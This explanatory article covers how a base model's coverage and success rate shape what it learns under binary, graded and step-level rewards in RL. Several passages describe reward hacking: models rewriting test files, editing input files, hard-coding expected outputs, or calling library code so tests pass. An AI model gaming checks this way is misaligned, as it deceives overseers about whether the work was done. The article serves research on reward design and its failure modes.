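# How the strength of a base model affects its use and gaming of rewards in reinforcement learning

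## What does it mean for a language model to exploit a reward?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Developers usually then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check a final answer against the known one or run a program against tests.

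RL starts from a base model, and the model being trained is called the policy. The base model matters more in RL than in imitation learning because the policy is trained on answers it generates itself, so an answer it never generates is never scored. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that RL on language models relies on what the model has already learned, whereas classical RL often starts from random behaviour.

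### One training step

Each step begins with a prompt, such as a programming problem. The policy assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and samples from them, so eight attempts usually give eight different programs. The reward function scores all eight. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make higher-scoring programs more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The next step uses the adjusted policy.

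The algorithm needs a standard for "better". Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes it from the other answers to the same prompt, which together form a group. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how well an answer ought to score; GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average. Each answer gets an advantage: its reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In symbols,

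Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards in the group. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one pushes it down. When the whole answer has one score, every token gets the same push, whether it sat in the clever part of the program or in the faulty part. Implementations also limit how far a single update can move the policy, and some add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

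Dividing by σ has a side effect. Take a group of sixteen answers in which a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If eight are correct, their advantages are +1 and those of the failures −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26. A rare success therefore pulls hard on the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. (If all sixteen score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.)

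### Three programs, three kinds of reward

Suppose the task is to write a program that reads a list of numbers and prints the median, and the reward function runs ten tests, six with lists of odd length and four with lists of even length. A correct program parses the input, sorts it, and takes the middle number if the length is odd or averages the two middle numbers if it is even. The policy samples three programs. Program A is correct. Program B doesn't average and fails the four even-length tests. Program C doesn't sort and passes only the one test whose list is already sorted.

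| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Binary reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage under the binary reward | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Graded reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Advantage under the graded reward | +1.18 | +0.09 | −1.27 |
| Step-level reward (parse, sort, odd, even) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

A binary reward, which papers also call sparse, is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It gives B and C the same score of 0, though B is one line away from a solution. A graded reward gives the whole answer one score that can fall between fail and pass. The version in the table is the share of tests passed, which *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the pass-rate reward. It gives B and C different scores, but it also makes B slightly more probable,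 although B is wrong.

A step-level reward scores each part of an answer separately. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) contrasts "process supervision", which rewards each correct step of reasoning, with "outcome supervision", which rewards only a correct final answer. In the median example, B and C each have one faulty step out of four, so their totals are equal, but the step scores show where each fault is. How the update uses this information depends on the algorithm. The step-level form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one. In program C, the parsing gets −0.89, the missing sort −1.34, and the two steps after it +0.89 and +0.45. The update therefore makes the sound code after the mistake more likely, but it also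 makes the equally sound parsing before the mistake less likely.

The word "dense" causes a lot of confusion because it covers both graded and step-level rewards. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, train models to plan trips with search tools. Their dense reward is graded and adds up sub-scores of the finished itinerary, such as the share of commonsense rules it satisfies. Clay and colleagues use "dense" both for a graded reward, which scores how few edits would turn the model's whole output into a target sentence, and for a step-level reward, which gives partial credit for intermediate steps in a mathematics problem. A graded reward such as a pass rate needs only the tests that a binary reward already uses, whereas a step-level reward needs something that can judge unfinished work.

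A designer can also use a staged reward, or curriculum reward, which starts graded and becomes binary partway through training. Li and colleagues rewarded the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 updates and then only full passes. Wu and colleagues switched from their summed sub-scores to a success-or-failure score. Partial credit is meant to guide the policy while it still fails every task, and to end before the policy learns to earn it without fully solving the tasks.

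### Learning from a reward and gaming it

Researchers say that a model "exploits" a reward in two different senses. In the first, the model learns the task from the reward. In *DeepSeekMath*, for example, RL on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. Its score also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese benchmark whose questions were not in the RL data, so it had learned something about mathematics.

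In the second sense, the model games the reward by raising its score without doing the intended task. For the median problem, a program could store the ten expected outputs and look them up. It would earn full marks under both the binary and the graded reward, but it could not find the median of any other list. *Countdown-Code* (2026) builds a test environment for this kind of gaming. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but the model can instead edit the file that holds the numbers or rewrite the test file so that it always reports success. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which models that should write their own low-level code for graphics processors call ready-made library functions instead and still pass the tests.

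A model can game a reward because the score used in training, the proxy reward, differs from the true reward, the score that would measure what the designer wanted. Even tests that look objective are proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) uses "exploit" to mean any software patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. An exploit can be unintentional, since an ordinary bug that weak tests miss gets the same reward as a rewritten test file, and the training update reinforces both.

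Gaming a reward is usually called reward hacking, but definitions vary. *Countdown-Code* defines a hack as a single answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares whole policies, and calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. The paper proves that, over the set of all probabilistic policies, such a change always exists unless the two rewards rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Nearly every imperfect reward is therefore hackable in theory, and the practical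 question is whether training finds such a change.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly the way people do.

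These definitions can give different results for an ordinary training run. Suppose RL raises the number of problems a model solves honestly from 20 to 50 out of 100, but also teaches it to rewrite the tests on ten others. That is ten hacks under the definition in *Countdown-Code*, but no reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the true reward went up. A claim that some model "hacks more" therefore means little unless we know whether it refers to the number of hacked answers or to net harm.

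### Size, general ability and coverage

A "strong" base model can mean one that is large, one that does well on most tasks, or one that is already fairly good at the task in question. Parameter count measures size and gives only a rough idea of the other two. For RL, the most informative property is coverage, the probability that the base model already assigns to good answers on the task.

Clay and colleagues measured how often four models produced a certain film quotation before any RL, using 10,000 samples from each. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.52% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B 0.48% and Qwen2-1.5B 0.31%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four and from the newer generation, never produced it, though its true rate could still be up to about 3 in 10,000. After fine-tuning on data that included the quotation, Qwen3-8B produced it 42.8% of the time. Reciting a quotation is a toy task, but the results show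 that a model's coverage can vary independently of its size.

Researchers usually measure coverage with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model's success rate on a prompt is p and the samples are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@16 of about 15% and a pass@100 of about 63%. In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives values that are too low on average. Li and colleagues use the standard correction. They generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k from the n includes at least one correct answer. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct answer in ten and k = 5, it is 50%, whereas putting the estimate p = 0.1 into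 the first formula gives 41%.

Two models with the same average pass@1 can differ at larger k. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and a second has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 16, the first is still at 50% and the second is close to 100%. Only the second gives RL something to reinforce on every problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes a related finding that models trained with RL beat their base models when each gets only a few samples, but the base models often catch up when k is large.

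Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make coverage exact. They take a reference distribution π of answers y to a prompt x, and ask how often an answer drawn from it is at least N times less probable under the model π̂:

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

The quantity measures how much the model misses, so lower is better. If the reference distribution produces a certain proof 10% of the time and the model writes it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so the model misses that proof at N = 50 and covers it at N = 200. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for picking a correct answer out of about N samples. For GRPO, they claim only that some form of coverage is probably necessary. They also found, on a graph-reasoning task, that coverage could get worse during training while the model's overall fit to the data kept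 improving, so a model that predicts text better is not necessarily a better starting point for RL.

### Which model is the "base"?

In the older usage, a base model is one that has only been pretrained. Such a model is often a poor starting point for RL because it may not follow the instructions or the answer format well enough to earn any reward. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL without prior SFT hardly converged for that reason. Most developers therefore run SFT first, and many papers then use "base" for whatever model RL starts from. Li and colleagues use the term for three models that had all been fine-tuned. Wu and colleagues keep "Base" for the model before their own SFT and start RL from the checkpoint after it. SFT made a large difference on their travel-planning task, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.1% to 19.7%. Since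 the model that matters for RL is the one it starts from, it is best to keep "base model" for that one and state what training it has already had.

Anyone choosing a reward for such a model has to ask what a model of this strength can learn from a binary, graded or step-level reward, and what it will do if the reward has flaws.

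## How much can a model learn from a reward it rarely earns?

Under a binary reward, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt unless the group contains at least one correct answer and at least one wrong one. How often that happens depends on the success rate p and the group size G. If the answers are independent, all G of them are correct with probability pᴳ, and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Every other outcome is a mixed group, so

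P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of eight this gives:

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Answers sampled per mixed group | Reward variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4% | 204 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 24 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 24 | 0.048 |

A weak model that succeeds once in 200 tries gets no signal from about 24 in 25 groups, while a saturated model that succeeds 95% of the time gets none from two in three. The lack of signal matters more for the weak model, because the saturated model has little left to learn on those prompts.

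Larger groups are mixed more often, but they don't reduce the number of answers needed per mixed group. At p = 0.005, a group of 64 is mixed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for a group of 8, but it uses eight times as many answers. Each mixed group therefore takes about 233 answers instead of 204. Discarding unanimous groups and sampling again doesn't reduce the number either, because a model that succeeds once in 200 tries needs about 200 tries per success, however the algorithm groups them.

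The average success rate over a dataset can also be misleading. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.5% and the other half 39.5%. The average is 20%, for which the table gives 83% mixed groups, but the actual share is 51%. For a given average, any spread in success rates lowers the share of mixed groups, because the formula is concave in p (its graph bends downwards everywhere).

The success rate p falls quickly as tasks get longer, because errors compound. If a derivation needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently, it completes only 0.6% of derivations, and about 5% of its groups of eight attempts are mixed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11%, and about 60% of its groups are mixed, which gives it over twelve times as many useful groups.

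### A run that stayed at zero

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward was 0.000 at all 156 steps. The reward was binary and the task was far too hard for the base model, so every attempt in every group failed and the policy never changed. In effect, the run used its training compute to measure the base model's success rate. Even if each step scored only one group of eight attempts, 1,248 failures in a row would put that rate below about 0.24%, with 95% confidence.

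Verma blames the choice of task and the lack of a curriculum (easier prompts before harder ones). With the same setup, the model began to learn once training started from an easier task. Verma doesn't name the task or the model, so the account illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong a model has to be.

A model can earn zero reward even when it has the ability to do the task. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before the model finished, so every answer failed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. The success rate that matters for RL therefore depends on the model and the rest of the setup, including the prompt, the length limit and the code that reads the answer.

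A model can still be learning when its reward is usually zero. Verma almost stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Every answer in those steps had failed, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. The book recommends logging the share of groups whose answers are all right and the share whose answers are all wrong, because the average reward can't show whether the prompts are too easy or too hard.

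The case where every answer in a group is right appears in a run on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at 94–95%. If a model averaged that accuracy on its training prompts, at most 34–39% of its groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones.

### What normalization does to small differences

A graded reward can let a model learn from a group of failed attempts by scoring some of them higher than others. GRPO's normalization then affects how much those differences count.

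Take a group of eight in which one answer scores s and the other seven score 0. The mean is s/8, and the standard deviation is s√7/8. The advantage of the best answer is

(s − s/8) / (s√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

and each of the others gets −1/√7 ≈ −0.38. The score s has cancelled out. It makes no difference whether the best answer earned full marks or 0.01, as long as the others earned nothing. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but that matters only when the scores differ by about as little as the constant.)

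More generally, the squared advantages in any group whose rewards differ add up to G, so GRPO gives every such group the same total push. This does limited harm under a binary reward, because the smallest possible standard deviation in a mixed group of eight is 0.33, and dividing by it magnifies differences at most threefold. A graded reward has no such limit, and with s = 0.01 the division magnifies the difference about 300 times.

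That is useful if 0.01 stands for real progress. But suppose a program must pass a hundred tests, and seven of the eight attempts crash while the eighth prints 0 for every input and happens to pass one test. The program that prints 0 gets exactly the same advantage as a full solution would have got in its place. Similarly, if a learned grader gives eight equally bad answers slightly different scores by chance, normalization enlarges these differences into advantages of ordinary size, and the policy moves in a random direction.

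Some algorithms preserve the size of the difference between rewards. RLOO, a leave-one-out method, subtracts the average reward of the other answers and does not rescale the result. If one answer in eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, the advantages are 1 and −0.14. If that answer scores 0.01 instead, they are 0.01 and −0.0014. A model trained this way therefore learns very little when rewards differ only slightly between answers.

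### Reward variance and learning speed

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn that observation into a theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They study RL from human feedback, where answers are scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Their central quantity is the reward variance of a prompt, the average squared distance between the reward of a sampled answer and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. It equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two sampled answers. For a binary reward, it is p(1 − p), the last column of the table above.

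Let t be the training time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by a chosen amount γ. The paper proves that

t ≥ c / (8L²J²) · V^(−1/3)

Here V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. L is the maximum answer length, J measures how strongly the network's next-token scores can respond to parameter changes during that time, and c is a number below 1 that depends on γ and the penalty for drifting from the initial policy. The bound holds whether t refers to the proxy reward or the true one.

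If all the likely answers score about the same, moving probability between them barely raises the average score, so the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is close to zero. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so the proof also has to show that the higher derivatives are small when the variance of the scores is low.

Because of the cube root, the minimum training time rises only by a factor of 3.7 when p falls from 0.5 to 0.005, even though the variance falls by a factor of 50. Actual training can be much slower than the minimum. Razin and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. If the reward model scores one good answer well above all others, and the drift penalty is small enough, the time needed grows at most in proportion to 1 divided by that answer's initial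 probability. Training could therefore take about 100 times as long if that probability were 0.005 instead of 0.5. A tabular policy can't transfer what it learns about one answer to another, so a real network may well learn faster.

A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Suppose the possible answers are good, mediocre and bad. A reward model that scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 ranks every pair correctly, but its scores have almost no variance, so the policy learns slowly. Another that scores them 1, 0 and 0.1 wrongly ranks the bad answer above the mediocre one, but moves the policy to the good answer quickly. Razin and colleagues prove, for tabular policies, that the gap in speed can be arbitrarily large even when the slow reward model is perfectly accurate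 and the fast one gets nearly every pair wrong.

A reward model's accuracy matters much more when it is used only to pick the best of N sampled answers than when it is used to train a model. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best answer, because this requires only a ranking.

Another consequence is that different initial policies need different reward models. The proof uses two good answers and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different answer. One set of policies often produces the first answer and almost never the second, and the other set does the reverse. All of these policies are equally strong as measured by average true reward. Yet each set learns quickly from the reward model that favours the answer it already produces often, and arbitrarily slowly from the other. A single measure of a base model's strength therefore isn't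 enough to choose a reward model for it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can compensate for low variance, but only when the gaps between scores are real. In the example with scores of 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500, a group containing one of each answer would get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, however small the gaps. Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant raises the variance but also amplifies the noise in a gradient estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, such scaling didn't change their results. Their theorems concern exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, so they don't strictly apply to GRPO's normalized update.

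The experiments give the argument some support. The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on example answers and then trained it by RLOO with seven different rewards. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. Five others were weaker reward models trained on different mixtures of data. The seventh was a copy of the true reward, altered to bring the scores closer together while keeping every ranking the same. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the true reward and 0.31 to 0.63 for the five weaker models.

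After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted that gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These results don't establish that accuracy does harm, because they cover few reward models and one was built to be accurate but slow to learn from. The paper also warns that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared.

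The direct comparison is more convincing. The doctored reward, which ranked every pair correctly, raised the true reward more slowly than weaker reward models that ranked at most 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the weaker models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on a weaker model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this is reward hacking if the true reward ends up lower than where it began.

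Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, and which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting model. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every starting model, and it produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward. Higher variance makes a policy change faster, but whether the change is useful depends on the reward model's accuracy. All these experiments used preference scores for general instructions. The theory extends to rewards from tests and answer checkers, but Razin and colleagues leave experiments on those to future work.

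### Coverage and the cost of finding a good answer

Reward variance depends mostly on the answers that the policy is likely to give, but a weak model's problem is often that it rarely gives a good answer. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how many samples any algorithm needs to find one.

They compare the base model with an ideal policy π*, which maximizes the expected reward minus β times its divergence from the base model. A small β lets the ideal policy move far away. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities, over all prompts x and answers y:

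C_cov = max π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)

Informally, C_cov is the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before one of them earns a high reward by chance. If the ideal policy writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in 10,000 tries, C_cov is at least 5,000.

The main result is a lower bound on the number of answers that an algorithm has to sample:

T_comp ≳ min{ C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

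where R_max is the largest possible reward and the symbol ≳ hides constant factors. The exponential is there because the divergence penalty limits how far the ideal policy can move, so that C_cov can never exceed it. The precise theorem has more conditions. With rewards scaled so that R_max = 1, an algorithm must either request scores for at least an eighth as many answers as exist, which is hopeless for text, or sample on the order of

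min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C* }

answers, where C* is the largest coverage coefficient that the algorithm must be able to handle, and d is the number of features that describe an answer.

In the proof, there is one good answer, and the base model rarely samples it. An algorithm can try to make this answer likely by adjusting the parameters, but only adjustments very close to the right direction help, and searching all directions takes a number of attempts that is exponential in d. It can instead keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about C_cov attempts. The bound holds even for an algorithm that can sample from every policy in the class it is searching.

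Each policy in that simple class reweights the base model's answers according to a fixed list of features. Foster and colleagues compare the class to a network in which only the last layer can change. RL usually changes the other layers too, and what a model learns from other problems might lead it to the hidden answer. The theorem shows that no algorithm is fast on every problem with poor coverage, but some of those problems may still be quick to solve.

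The paper also distinguishes the number of answers an algorithm samples from the number it needs scored. Earlier work showed that a suitable algorithm needs only about d²/ε² scores to get within ε of the ideal policy, even with poor coverage. Foster and colleagues introduce SpannerSampling, which also needs few scores and keeps the number of samples polynomial in C_cov. It draws many answers from the base model but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already scored. It then fits a reward estimate to these scores and uses it to choose among further samples.

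This helps most when scoring takes a lot of time or money, as with human judges or slow proof checkers. Standard GRPO scores every answer it samples, and when the reward is a quick test, sampling takes longer than scoring. Verma reports that generating answers usually took the large majority of each step's time. The lower bound therefore applies to sampling, which already takes the most time in training.

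A model can cover each step of an answer well but cover the whole answer poorly. In the ten-step derivation above, a perfect policy is at most 1.67 times as likely as the model to take the right step at any point, but about 165 times as likely to get the whole derivation right. Foster and colleagues prove that when an algorithm explores from partial answers, the number of samples it needs can depend on the per-step ratio. The reduction in samples can be exponential in the number of steps. The result requires the ideal policy to have a simple step-by-step form, and they regard the algorithm as a proof of concept because the number of samples it needs grows steeply with the other quantities in the problem.

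### Where coverage comes from

C_cov is a worst-case measure, so a single answer can determine it. Suppose the ideal policy gives 1% of its probability to an odd answer that the base model produces once in a billion tries. C_cov is then at least 10 million, even if the base model covers the other 99% perfectly. Chen and colleagues instead use Cov_N, the share of good answers that the model misses, which is only 1% here at N = 1,000. They prove that picking the best of about N samples falls short of the ideal success rate by roughly Cov_N, or about one percentage point in this case.

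The main theorem of Chen and colleagues explains how a model can acquire coverage from next-token prediction. Coverage is hard to predict from the pretraining loss because the model's small errors add up over a whole answer. A divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. Under the simplest bound based on that divergence, keeping the shortfall to 10% takes about e^(10/0.1) samples, a number with 44 digits. The theorem instead bounds Cov_N directly. Its bound shrinks as N and the number of training examples grow, and it doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the answer.

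The two measures can differ greatly when some answers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 answers in the training data is of a rare kind, and a model is trained on 1,000 examples from that data. There is a 90% chance that none of the examples is of the rare kind, and the best fit to them would then give that kind a probability of zero. This makes the divergence from the true distribution infinite, even though the model misses only 0.01% of the answers.

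In RL, unfortunately, the rare kind of answer may be the correct one. Chen and colleagues show how a model's coverage of its training data carries over to coverage of a task. If a tenth of the data's answers to a prompt are correct, a model that misses a share ε of the data misses at most about 10ε of the correct answers, provided it draws ten times as many samples. If only one answer in 10,000 is correct, the factor is 10,000, and missing 0.01% of the data can mean missing every correct answer. Good pretraining on average therefore doesn't guarantee coverage of a task for which the training data contain almost no correct answers.

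The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly, and that training finds the best fit to the examples. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes one small step per batch, the authors prove that coverage can get worse as answers get longer, and that normalizing the gradients removes this problem in their simplified model. Cov_N usually can't be computed, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the training data, so in practice pass@k has to stand in for it.

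### How prompts help each other

The lower bound of Foster and colleagues needs only a single prompt, but real training uses thousands, all of which change the same parameters. A model that learns to set up equations on easy problems may begin to solve hard ones on which its success rate was practically zero. Starting from an easier task relies on this transfer, but none of the three theoretical papers predicts how much to expect. The bound of Razin and colleagues allows for it indirectly because it uses the average variance over the training prompts, so performance on a prompt with no variance can still improve if the other prompts have enough.

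The success rate also changes during training. If transfer or luck raises p from 0.005 to 0.05, the share of mixed groups of eight rises from 4% to 34%, and the model gets more than eight times as many useful comparisons from the same number of samples. The theory is therefore compatible with a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise, and also with a flat stretch that never ends. At the start, the two look the same on a graph of average reward.

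These calculations are less reassuring if the reward has a flaw. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers pass the tests through some trick, whether the model is weak or strong. If the weak model solves the task honestly 0.5% of the time, four out of five of its rewarded answers are tricks. If the strong model solves it honestly half of the time, only about one in 26 of its rewarded answers is a trick. The trick gives the weak model more mixed groups than its honest answers alone would, but the model mostly learns the trick from them.

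## Can a graded reward teach a model something it almost never does?

A model can learn from a graded reward before its first success, but this helps only if learning from failed attempts that score higher moves it closer to success. Clay and colleagues tested this by varying how often a model produced a target before RL began, then training it on either kind of reward. The target was the film quotation described in the discussion of coverage above.

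### Raising and suppressing the starting probability

The exact string was "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". Clay and colleagues made two altered copies of each of four Qwen models. They made the string more likely in one copy by SFT on a mixture of film quotations, 20% of which were the target. In the other copy, they reversed the training objective to increase the model's error on the target, until the copy never produced it in 10,000 samples.

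Their binary reward is 0 unless the answer contains the exact string. (If it does, the score falls from 1 towards 0.5 as the amount of extra text grows, to discourage rambling.) Their graded reward is

r = 1 − D/n

where D is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two strings. The target has 68 characters. An answer that stops after "chocolates" is 36 characters short and scores 0.47, and one with a single wrong letter scores 0.985.

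The table gives each model's probability of producing the target.

| Model | Before RL | After binary reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, raised by SFT | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, raised by SFT | 28.75% | 99.6% | over 98% |
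| Qwen3-1.7B, raised by SFT | 14.04% | 98.7% | below the binary result |
| Qwen2-1.5B, raised by SFT | 7.96% | 92.5% | over 90% |
| All four, suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the binary reward, Qwen2-7B learned from a starting probability of 3.5%, but only after about 40 steps without visible progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%. Clay and colleagues describe this run as a complete failure, although the rate rose twentyfold. With eight answers per group, about a quarter of Qwen2-7B's groups would initially contain both successes and failures, compared with less than 4% of Qwen3-1.7B's.

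The graded reward made a large difference only for the two models that started between 0.3% and 0.5%. Above that range, the binary reward already worked. The graded reward did worse than the binary one for the copy of Qwen3-1.7B that SFT had raised to 14%. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the string exactly right, because a near miss earns almost as much.

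The two smallest models started with almost the same probability of producing the exact string but ended at 48.8% and 7.0%. That starting probability alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model can learn from partial credit. How often it produces near misses may matter more. The difference may also be due to chance, since the results don't show how much repeated runs vary.

Qwen3-8B, the largest model, didn't learn the string from either reward. Clay and colleagues say this is because the target never appeared in its samples. That explains the failure under the binary reward, but edit distance can rank answers that all lack the target. Length may explain why that reward failed too. An answer of n characters that is longer than the target can score at most 68/n, so a 1,000-character answer scores at most 0.068. Another possible reason is that an answer can gain a few matching letters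 without getting any closer to the right sentence.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. Their quotation results support a narrower claim. The model that gained the most from partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B, already had a 91% chance of producing the target at least once in 500 samples, and every model that started at zero stayed at zero.

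SFT helped Qwen3-8B far more than the graded reward did, since training with the binary reward after SFT took the model to 100%. SFT requires examples of the right answer, but the designer also has to know the right answer to use edit distance as a reward.

### Credit for steps in one mathematics problem

Copying a sentence involves no reasoning, so Clay and colleagues repeated the comparison on a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The task is to count the integer pairs (x, y), with both numbers between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A solver who counts (0, 0) twice gets 118.

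For the graded version, a 32-billion-parameter model checks each finished answer for five milestones, from setting up the factorization to subtracting the double-counted pair. The milestones are worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones are worth more to give the model being trained a reason to continue after the easy ones. A final answer of 117 earns 1 and a final answer of 118 earns 0.6, with deductions for repetitive reasoning and for ignoring the answer format. The training algorithm receives only the total reward for each answer.

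Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 5 correct answers out of 128 (3.9%) before RL, 13 (10.2%) after training on the binary reward and 118 (92.2%) after training with credit for steps. Luck could explain most of the difference between 5 and 13, but not the difference between 13 and 118. A copy that SFT had raised to 26.6% reached about 86% with either reward. As with the quotation, partial credit made much difference only when the starting probability was low.

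The experiment has serious limits. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result doesn't show whether it could solve another equation of this kind. They also built the scorer from the known solution and accounted for the most likely wrong answer, which few designers can do for thousands of problems. Still, the experiment shows that accurate information about partial progress can be enough to make a rare success common.

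Even after training with credit for intermediate steps, the suppressed copy of the model never answered 117, but its average reward rose to about 0.6. That is the score for answering 118 and also the total credit for the five milestones. Clay and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the model relearned the intermediate steps. If so, partial credit helped it recover those steps but not the final answer.

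### Step rewards that vanish when every answer fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several methods meant for rare rewards, and none worked. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths in a star-shaped graph. The prompt lists the connections between nodes, and the model must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would succeed one time in ten. The base model never succeeded, so choosing the right branch can't have been its only difficulty.

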